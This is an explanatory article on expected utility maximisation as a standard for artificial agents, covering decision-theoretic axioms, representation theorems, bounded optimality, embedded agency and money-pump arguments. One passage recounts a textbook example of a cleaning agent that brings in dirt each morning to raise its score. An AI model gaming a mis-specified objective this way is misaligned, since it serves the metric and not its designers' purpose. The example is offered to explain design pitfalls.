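# Expected utility maximisation as a standard for artificial agents, and where predictors and self-reference put it in dispute

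## What it means to maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the consequences of each option are uncertain. An agent that maximises expected utility gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome. For each option, it weights these numbers by how probable the outcomes are and adds them up, then takes the option with the highest total. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed the theory with people in mind. AI researchers then adopted it as their account of what a rational machine would do, and many arguments about how advanced AI systems will behave still start from it.

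### The terms and the formula

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person or a robot. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. If a delivery robot also cares about lateness and damage, "the parcel arrived" is not an outcome, because it leaves them out.

Agents usually choose actions rather than outcomes, and an action may lead to any of several outcomes. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, define a lottery as a probability distribution over outcomes, which they write as a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The term covers ordinary actions as well as gambling, such as walking down a slippery corridor, where the agent may arrive or fall.

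The probabilities in a lottery can be objective chances, like those of a fair die. More often the agent has only credences, which are its degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Expected utility theorists often interpret the probabilities as credences, as R. A. Briggs explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, though the mathematics doesn't require this interpretation.

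In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers A to B when it judges A more desirable, or more worth choosing. Many economists instead identify preferences with dispositions to choose, so that preferring tea means nothing more than being disposed to pick it. The difference matters for machines because an observer can record everything a robot picks without learning whether anything inside it counts as a judgement.

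A utility, finally, is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. It need not track money or pleasure, and it need not be selfish. With these terms in place, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(outcome of a in s)

where the sum runs over the states *s*, the ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control. P(s) is the agent's credence in a state, and u is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

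### A robot chooses a corridor

In a worked example from the chapter *One-Off Decisions* of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, a robot has to reach the mail room. The short way passes a flight of stairs, where the robot has a 20% chance of an accident. The long way is slower but reduces the chance to 1%. The robot can also wear pads, which add weight and make an accident less damaging but no less likely.

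| Option | Utility if it has an accident | Utility if it does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, no pads | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Long way, no pads | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |
| Short way, pads | 35 | 95 | 83 |
| Long way, pads | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |

Suppose first that no pads are available. The short way has an expected utility of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.6, and the long way 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. The short way is slightly better, even though an accident on it is nearly the worst possible outcome. If pads are available, the robot does best to wear them and take the short way, for an expected utility of 83.

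The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If the accident risk on the short way is 22%, a robot that has no pads should take the long way. A robot that has pads should take the short way without them if the risk is below about 13.5%, take the short way wearing them if it is between there and about 26%, and take the long way without them if it is higher.

The designers give the best outcome a utility of 100 and the worst 0, and place everything else by comparison with lotteries between those two. A padded accident on the short way gets 35 because the robot should be indifferent between having that accident for certain and a lottery with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The endpoints are arbitrary, and multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding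 the same amount to each, never changes which action comes out on top. But decisions under risk depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough. If the utility of a safe trip by the long way without pads rose from 80 to 82, every outcome would keep its place in the ranking, but that route would now score 81.2 and beat the short way without pads.

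The formula uses P(s), the probability of a state that the agent does not control, but the robot's chance of an accident depends on the route it takes. Poole and Mackworth handle this by using the probability of an accident given the chosen route. The alternative is to describe the states more finely, such as "the robot would slip on the short way but not on the long way". The robot's choice does not affect which of these finer states holds, and the totals come out the same. Briggs sets out the conditions under which the two methods must agree. The main one is that the agent's acts are probabilistically independent of the states, so that learning what the agent does would be no evidence about which state it is in. The example meets this condition because how slippery the floor is does not depend on what the robot decides.

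### Three claims that share a name

Someone who defends expected utility maximisation for machines may be making any of three claims. The normative claim is that a rational agent ought to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The predictive claim is that sufficiently capable agents will behave as if they were maximising expected utility. The design claim is that engineers should build machines that calculate expected utilities and act on the result.

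The normative claim concerns the fit between an agent's choices and its own beliefs and wants. It puts no limit on the wants themselves, so a robot that wanted to fall downstairs could satisfy it perfectly. The standard can be correct even if nobody lives up to it. It is the prevailing view of instrumental rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends), but it is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main sources of difficulty: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

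The predictive claim is only that an agent will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. A robot that does no arithmetic and just follows a fixed rule to put on pads and go the short way behaves, in this building and on this errand, exactly like a maximiser with the utilities in the table. So the claim could be true of a system that has no stored utility function. Because it is so general, the claim yields few forecasts by itself. To predict which corridor a maximiser will take, one has to know roughly what it wants and what it believes. Economists have long used the theory to describe or predict people's choices, but it predicts them badly in many real situations. That is some reason for caution about extending it to other capable agents, though not a decisive one, since machines may not share our particular weaknesses.

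The design claim needs support that neither of the other two claims supplies. A machine might calculate correctly from poor credences, or reach the right answer too late to use it. It also needs a utility function, which someone has to write or find a way for the machine to learn. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a cleaning agent that its designers score by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning so that it can clean it up. It may be maximising expected utility correctly, but its designers gave it the wrong quantity to maximise.

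An argument for one of these claims therefore does not by itself establish another. For example, showing that non-maximisers are irrational does not show that engineers will produce rational machines, or that explicit calculation is a good way to produce them.

### How the standard entered artificial intelligence

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should value a risky prospect by the expected utility of its returns, rather than follow the convention of using the expected returns themselves (Zappia, 2026, *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*). His reason was that an extra ducat means less to the rich than to the poor. Paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 can therefore be sensible for a rich man but would be foolish for a pauper.

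Bernoulli took the probabilities for granted. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wanted to measure degrees of belief and strengths of desire together, using only an agent's preferences among bets. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability and treated probability as a condition of consistency within the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. A machine can have credences in that sense whether or not it feels confident. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, and by the 1950s the approach was becoming mainstream in economics.

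According to the history in Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), artificial intelligence started with a logical definition of rationality, which John McCarthy put forward in 1958 and Allen Newell restated in 1981. On this definition, if an agent believes that an action is certain to achieve one of its goals, it should take that action. This doesn't help the delivery robot choose a corridor, because neither one guarantees a safe arrival. With probabilities and utilities, the robot can compare the two corridors despite the uncertainty.

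By the time of Russell and Norvig's textbook, a rational agent had come to mean one that does as well as can be expected on its evidence. Rationality, they write, "is concerned with expected success given what has been perceived". They give the example of a pedestrian who crosses a street and is hit by a door falling from a passing airliner. Crossing was still rational, since most such crossings succeed and nobody could have foreseen the door. The definition sensibly doesn't require a rational agent to be right every time, since no designer can promise that.

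### Machines that cannot afford the calculation

A designer may not be able to promise a machine that is always rational. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, objected to the picture of a chooser with unlimited powers. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he proposed studying behaviour compatible with the information and computational capacities that organisms actually possess.

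Russell and Subramanian turned the objection into a criticism of AI's foundations. A perfectly rational agent, in their terms, maximises expected utility at every instant, given the information it has acquired. But choosing requires computation, which takes time, so no such agents exist outside trivial environments. They considered two ways of relaxing the ideal. A program has calculative rationality if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program could meet that standard and still take 10^50 times too long to move. A program has metalevel rationality if it also chooses the best sequence of computations to run before acting. But choosing among computations takes computation too, and is often harder than the original problem.

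Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is bounded optimality. For a given machine and class of environments, the bounded-optimal program is the one that performs best among all the programs the machine can run, with the time it spends computing counted against it. The attraction, as Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence*, is that some program is certain to meet this standard. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, must do better than the rest. Russell and Subramanian also showed how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example.

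The objection seems to defeat the crudest version of the design claim, that a machine should calculate the full sum before every move, but it weakens the normative claim much less. Bounded optimality still ranks programs by their expected utility, so designers can use the standard to judge a machine even if the machine never applies it.

The object being judged is now the program that produces the actions, and this can change the verdict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. When unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, constant defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern from which neither player gains by departing alone. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with suitably limited memory also have an essentially cooperative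 equilibrium. Cooperation between such players is therefore not just a bad approximation of how unlimited reasoners play.

### Two assumptions about the agent's place in the world

Bounded optimality drops the assumption of unlimited computing power but keeps the usual separation between agent and environment. In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment's next state depends on its present state and the agent's action, but on nothing else about the agent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls such models dualistic, meaning that the agent is distinct from its environment and influences it only through actions, and that the environment has no other information about the agent.

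A predictor is anything in the agent's surroundings that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. It need not be infallible or mysterious. For example, a caretaker might have a copy of the delivery robot's program, run it every morning, and wax the floor by the stairs on days when the copy goes that way. The robot's choice does not cause the waxing, since the caretaker finished an hour ago, but it is excellent evidence that the floor is waxed. The two ways of calculating expected utility agreed because we tacitly assumed that the state of the world was independent of how the agent decides, and here that assumption fails. Should the robot use the probability of wax given that it goes the short way, or its credence that the floor is already waxed, whatever it now does? The classic case in which the answers diverge is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a predictor who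 fills boxes with money.

An agent reasons about itself when it is part of the world it is trying to predict, because its own program and upcoming decision are among the facts it has to work out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and her own choice of action is one of the facts about it.

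The theory of ideal agents is largely about agents that are separate from their environments. Its best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as an agent that believes it interacts with its environment from the outside, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. A delivery robot built on that model could learn a great deal about corridors, but it could not consider the possibility that someone might open its casing and change its program.

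Self-reference therefore threatens the assumption that the agent stands outside whatever it models. Maximising expected utility requires comparing what would happen if the agent took each of its possible actions. Alexei can do this by trying different inputs to the game in his head. Emmy will take only one action, and if she knows her own program well enough to work out which, she has to evaluate the others knowing that she will not take them.

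## From axioms about preference to a utility function

The delivery robot's designers set its utilities by asking which gamble was worth as much as each outcome. This works only if the robot's preferences are orderly enough for that question to have an answer. A representation theorem states precisely how orderly they must be, in the form of axioms, and proves that any agent whose preferences satisfy those axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.

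### The four axioms

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the agent has preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. The notation L ≽ M means the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. If the reverse also holds, the agent is indifferent (L ~ M); otherwise, it strictly prefers L (L ≻ M). The expression pL + (1 − p)M stands for a gamble that yields L with probability p and M otherwise.

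| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | If M lies strictly between L and N, some gamble on L and N is better than M and another is worse. | If L ≻ M ≻ N, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N |
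| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, keeps their order. | For 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N |

Completeness allows indifference but excludes a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to either option. The axiom's strength depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if preferences are only dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically as long as the agent has to choose something. If preferences are judgements, an agent may have no judgement about some pairs of options, and many philosophers deny that a rational agent must form one.

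Transitivity looks safer, but it has critics too. Suppose you focus on speed when you compare cars A and B, safety when you compare B and C, and beauty when you compare A and C. You could then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies that if the comparison really changes what a car is worth to you, the description of each option should include the comparison, and your preferences are then no longer circular.

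Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, at some tiny risk of being killed by traffic, even though they say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars.

The continuity axiom needs the word "strictly". Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but stated the axiom so that M may tie with L. If they tie, some gamble between L and the worse N must be preferred to L itself, which contradicts the independence axiom. As printed, only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms. The proof can still be correct, because the computer checks the steps from the axioms to the conclusion, not the choice of axioms. The steps that follow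 need only the strict version.

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. It rests on the idea that whatever two lotteries have in common gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The notation also contains an implicit assumption that the agent cares only about the final probabilities, not about how many draws produce them. In one of Li's examples, the agent has a 60% chance of playing a lottery with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for three prizes, and otherwise plays one with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The theorem treats this as a single lottery with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw fits the theorem only if the suspense is counted as part of the outcome.

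### Building the function

Suppose that the robot's errand can end in three ways: the parcel arrives on time, late or smashed. The proof begins by ranking these. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite set of outcomes has a best member and a worst. Here the best is "on time", which gets a utility of 1, and the worst is "smashed", which gets 0. (If the robot were indifferent between all three, every outcome would get 0 and there would be nothing left to prove.)

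The next step is to prove a lemma that, of two gambles between the best and the worst outcome, the robot must prefer the one with the better odds. Suppose the first gamble gives a 70% chance of "on time", the second gives a 30% chance, and both otherwise give "smashed". The gambles share a 30% chance of "on time" and a 30% chance of "smashed". In the remaining 40%, the first gives "on time" and the second gives "smashed". By independence, the shared part makes no difference, so the robot prefers the first gamble.

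The next step is to place "late" on the scale. We can raise the gamble's chance of "on time" gradually from 0 to 1 and ask at each value whether the robot prefers the gamble or a late parcel for certain. Completeness guarantees an answer each time. By the lemma and transitivity, the answer switches only once, from the late parcel to the gamble. The robot must be indifferent at the switching point, because by continuity a strict preference there would survive a slight change in the odds, and the switch would have to be somewhere else. If the switch comes at 75%, "late" gets a utility of 0.75.

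The last step extends the scale to every lottery. Consider two routes:

| Route | On time | Late | Smashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 70% | 5% |

Neither route is obviously better, because A is more often punctual and B is safer. But the robot is indifferent between a late parcel and a 75% chance of a punctual one, so by independence we can substitute the second for the first within each route. Route A is then equivalent to a gamble with a 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.8 chance of "on time", and route B to one with a 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.775 chance. By transitivity, the robot ranks the routes as it ranks these two gambles, and by the lemma it prefers A. The numbers 0.8 and 0.775 are also the expected utilities of the two routes. The theorem states that the robot prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, and this holds because expected utility is the chance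 of the best outcome in an equivalent gamble.

The endpoints are arbitrary, as they were for the corridors, and any two utility functions whose expectations represent the same preferences over lotteries differ only in their zero point and unit. Conversely, anyone who maximises the expectation of such a function satisfies all four axioms. An agent that violates one of them therefore has no utility function of this kind, and anyone who disputes expected utility maximisation over lotteries has to dispute at least one of the axioms.

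### Savage and the source of the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with stated probabilities, but ordinary decisions rarely do. A mountaineer may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far they apply to the day of her climb. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both an agent's credences and its utilities from its preferences.

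Savage distinguished states from outcomes and treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. Preferences over acts can reveal beliefs about states. If you would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails, you presumably think heads more likely. Savage therefore defined an agent as considering one event at least as probable as another if it is at least as willing to have a prize depend on the first as on the second.

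Besides completeness and transitivity, Savage needed several conditions to make the definition work. How much the agent likes an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the size of the prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. The agent must prefer some acts to others, since indifference between all acts would reveal no beliefs. It must also be possible to divide the states as finely as necessary, for instance by adding the results of more and more coin tosses.

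The remaining condition, the sure-thing principle, corresponds to independence. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. In Savage's example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would, so he concludes that he should buy.

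Savage proved from these axioms that exactly one probability function represents the agent's credences. This function and a utility function, which is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, determine each act's expected utility, and the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility.

Savage's agent must have preferences over every possible act, meaning every assignment of outcomes to states, including nonsensical ones. If how much you like lemonade depends on the weather, the outcome has to be something like "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the agent must then also have preferences over an act that produces this outcome in cold weather. A 2018 result by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, reduces this requirement. It recovers essentially Savage's conclusion with only two constant acts (a constant act gives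 the same outcome in every state).

### When the act changes the odds

The businessman's reasoning is sound only if buying the property does not affect the election. Savage's theorem needs the same assumption throughout: the states must not depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a woman who enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to quit. She might naturally take her states to be an early death and a long life. With some made-up utilities, her decision looks like this:

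| Act | Early death | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Keep smoking | 10 | 100 |
| Quit | 0 | 90 |

Smoking gives her 10 more utility whether she dies early or lives long. An act that is better in every state dominates the alternative, so by dominance reasoning she should keep smoking. This conclusion is absurd because smoking makes an early death more likely. Suppose her chance of an early death is 50% if she smokes and 20% if she quits. Then smoking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55, and quitting has 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 90 = 72.

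The same problem arises in the robot's choice of corridor. If the robot wears no pads, the short way has the higher utility whether or not there is an accident, so a robot that followed dominance would go past the stairs however dangerous they were.

Savage's remedy, which also worked for the corridors, is to use states that the decision does not alter, such as how the smoker's body would react to smoking. A suitable set of states may always exist, but to choose it the theorist has to know which states the agent regards as independent of its acts. That is already a fact about the agent's credences, which Savage meant to derive from its preferences. It is also not obvious whether the independence must be causal or probabilistic, which matters in cases like the caretaker's waxed floor.

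### Acts as propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem by giving up Savage's division of the world. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), everything that an agent believes or wants is a proposition, a description that is either true or false. "It will rain" is one, and so is "I keep smoking". An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. It has a probability and a desirability like any other, and Jeffrey calculates the desirability as

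Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) · Des(pᵢ)

where the pᵢ are mutually exclusive ways in which p could be true, covering all the possibilities, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of each given p.

For the smoker, "I keep smoking" divides into smoking with an early death and smoking with a long life. The formula weights these by their probabilities given that she smokes, so it gives 55 without requiring independent states. The agent needs preferences only among propositions it considers possible, so nonsensical acts aren't needed either. The formula also applies to the waxed floor, but there it counts the evidence that the robot's route provides, which causal decision theorists object to.

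The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem, and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) explains how it relates to the older models. Preferences must again be complete, transitive and continuous, and every proposition must be divisible into finer ones. Two further axioms replace independence and the sure-thing principle.

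Averaging requires a disjunction to rank between its parts. If a late parcel is better than a smashed one, "late or smashed" is better than "smashed" and worse than "late". Impartiality is harder to motivate. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions p and q, and that r is incompatible with both and better than either. If the agent is also indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", it must think p and q equally probable, because r would otherwise carry more weight when paired with the less probable one. It should therefore remain indifferent if any other proposition replaces r. Jeffrey acknowledged, "The axiom is there because we need it". In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

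Besides avoiding bad tables, treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions lets an agent split a vague option into more precise ones without rebuilding its model. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses this framework to model human, institutional and artificial agents that are unsure of their own values. In its example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that "divide the orange" covers several different acts. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing it suits both. The drawback of the framework is that the agent must assign probabilities to its own acts. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense for someone who is still deciding. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

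The flexibility of Jeffrey's theory also comes with a loss of uniqueness, because two different sets of credences and desirabilities can fit exactly the same preferences. AI researcher Abram Demski's *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* gives an example with two paths and two equally probable worlds. The left path is better in "Left World" and the right path in "Right World". The second pair of columns below describes the same preferences with different numbers.

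| Path and world | Credence | Desirability | Alternative credence | Alternative desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

To get the alternative figures, multiply each credence by one plus half the desirability, then divide the desirability by the same factor. The product stays the same, and so does the preference order over propositions. Going left scores 0.25 and going right −0.25 in the first version, compared with about 0.22 and −0.29 in the second. But in the first version the choice of path is no evidence about the world, while in the second the probability of Left World is 67% given the left path and 29% given the right. So even if we knew all of this agent's preferences,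 we could not tell whether it regards its own act as evidence about the world.

The ambiguity disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit. It also disappears if the theorist adds axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable, as Joyce suggests, or includes conditional propositions ("if this, then that"), as Richard Bradley does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the ambiguity may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Joyce thinks the theory is right on this point, because we should not expect reasonable conditions on preference to settle everything an agent believes.

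### Wald's complete class theorem

Writers on AI often use a result from statistics, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which starts from policies rather than preferences over gambles. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) sets out the case with finitely many worlds, observations and actions. Each policy earns some score in each world. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Suppose there are two worlds and three actions, with scores of (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1). None of these actions dominates another. But tossing a fair coin between the first and third has an expected score of 5.5 in both worlds, so the second action is inadmissible once the agent can randomise. No expected utility maximiser would choose the second action either, whatever its credences about the two worlds.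 The theorem shows more generally that every admissible policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of credences to the worlds. The proof draws a line, or in more dimensions a hyperplane, between the scores that the agent can achieve and those that would improve on the policy, and its slope gives the credences. Conversely, a policy that maximises expected utility is admissible if the credences give every world a positive probability.

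These two directions do not combine into a simple equivalence when there are infinitely many actions. A commenter on Demski's post described a forecaster who loses points according to the square of the error and always announces a zero chance of heads. This policy is admissible because no other policy does as well if the coin always lands tails, but it is optimal only for someone certain of tails. The commenter also noted that finding credences to fit a policy after the fact does not show that the agent used them to choose it.

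### What the theorems leave out

None of these theorems involves exploitation. The three representation theorems connect axioms about preference to a numerical description, and contain no traders, bets against the agent or sure losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes a numerical score for each action in each world, which makes the agent's preferences within a world complete and transitive from the start. It therefore cannot show that an agent with preferential gaps will end up with a dominated policy.

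None of the theorems justifies its axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, for example, assumes the four axioms. Showing that a rational agent must satisfy them, or that a capable machine will, takes a separate argument, and money pumps are the usual attempt at one.

Anyone who applies the theorems to a machine also has to find out what it prefers. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) points out that the classical theorems take preferences over lotteries, acts or propositions as given, whereas someone studying a system may have only its behaviour. Even a complete list of preferences might not reveal the system's internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the credences and utilities in Savage's theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, although they may well be the best explanation of its preferences.

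The theorems also don't make utility a measure of felt value. The 0.75 for "late" represents the robot's attitude to a gamble, not how pleasant lateness is. Likewise, if two travellers rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and accept exactly the same gambles among the three, their utilities match, even if one would be overjoyed to go to Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad option.

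## Money pumps for transitivity and completeness

Philosophers argue for the axioms by describing what could happen to an agent that violates them. A money pump is a series of choices, known to the agent in advance, in which its preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. The argument is that preferences that expose an agent to a money pump are irrational.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent that ends up with less of something it cares about, and gains nothing in return, has followed a dominated strategy. The loss need not be money, and nobody has to profit from it or set out to exploit the agent.

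A Dutch book applies the same idea to credences. It is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry, so it spends 1.20 on tickets that together pay exactly 1. Dutch books support the claim that credences should obey the laws of probability. They don't restrict which outcomes an agent may prefer, so the axioms about preference need separate money-pump arguments.

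### The pump against cyclic preferences

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) tries to defend all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in this way. It opens with an example from 1955, in which a university dean offers a candidate three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige is worth a slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. Starting with A, he pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. He then has the same contract as before and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

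The argument works even if the agent pays only once. In the standard version, the agent starts with A and trades it for C, then C for B, and finally B for A−, which is A less a small fee. It accepts the last trade because it presumably prefers A to B by some margin, so a small enough fee will not reverse the preference.

This version is weak because an agent that does not know what is coming may lose through ignorance rather than through a fault in its preferences. Suppose instead that the agent knows about all three offers in advance. It can then use backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last choice and using that to decide the choice before. At the third offer it would swap B for A−. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leaves the agent with C, which it prefers, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer then leads to C and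 refusing it leaves the agent with A, so it accepts, stops at C, and pays nothing.

The Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* also works against this agent, because the payment comes first. The agent again starts with A and knows the whole series.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A− and the trading ends | It receives offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets B and the trading ends | It receives offer 3 |
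| 3 | It gets C | It keeps A |

At the third offer the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A− and B, so it takes A−. It has paid for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. If the agent's preferences stay the same when every option improves by a penny, the exploiter can lengthen the series until the opening payment exceeds a million dollars.

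Repeating any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all, can also exploit an agent with foresight. But this works only if the agent is sure that it would choose rationally even after having chosen irrationally, and it is hard to see why a rational agent must be sure of that. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* raises this worry about older pumps and presents the Upfront Money Pump, which avoids it because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without making a mistake. It would take C there, so its choice at the second offer was between B and C, and refusing B was a mistake. The same reasoning shows that it could not have reached the second offer without a mistake. The agent therefore needs to trust itself only in situations that it can reach by choosing rationally.

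### What the argument assumes

The case against cyclic preferences uses the following premises:

- A rational agent uses backward induction, at least at choice points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- What is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. This is Decision-Tree Separability.
- An agent that prefers one option to another would still prefer it if it were very slightly worse.
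- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free.
- If certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
- The pump is possible, meaning that someone could really offer these outcomes in this order.

The fifth premise makes the likelihood of a pump irrelevant. Gustafsson does not claim that cyclic preferences are costly in practice, so we cannot predict from the argument alone that AI systems will avoid them.

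A defender of cyclic preferences can challenge the last premise with Broome's point about the cars, that describing the options more finely can remove the cycle. Someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home might say that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. But unlimited redescription would make any sequence of choices consistent, because an agent could always say that it dislikes "A− when I could have kept A" more than plain A−.

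Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. It is rational to care about cowardice but not, in his view, about having once been able to keep A, because that lost opportunity is a sunk cost. This restricts what an agent may care about, which expected utility theory usually leaves to the agent. Someone who rejects the restriction can escape the pump, but only by accepting that agents may care about missed opportunities for their own sake.

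Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because an infinite series of offers seems to trap even an agent with impeccable preferences. Suppose an exploiter offers you a little more money at each step, but you must return it all and pay a fee if you never stop. Each step looks like an improvement, but taking them all leaves you worse off. The answer again uses foresight. If rationality required you to accept every offer, you would know at the start that accepting the first one leads to paying the fee, so you should refuse it. Rationality therefore can't require you to accept every offer. It is less clear where you should stop, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer.

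### From cycles to transitivity and continuity

An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose you care only about the taste of your coffee. You cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so you are indifferent within each pair. But you can taste the difference between one and three, and you prefer three. You do not strictly prefer two lumps to three, so the Upfront Money Pump does not work on you without modification.

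Small charges turn these preferences into a cycle. Suppose one lump is free, two cost a cent and three cost two cents. You prefer three lumps for two cents to one for free, if the difference in taste is worth that much to you. But one lump tastes the same to you as two, and two the same as three, so you prefer one for free to two for a cent, and two for a cent to three for two cents. An exploiter can now use the Upfront Money Pump.

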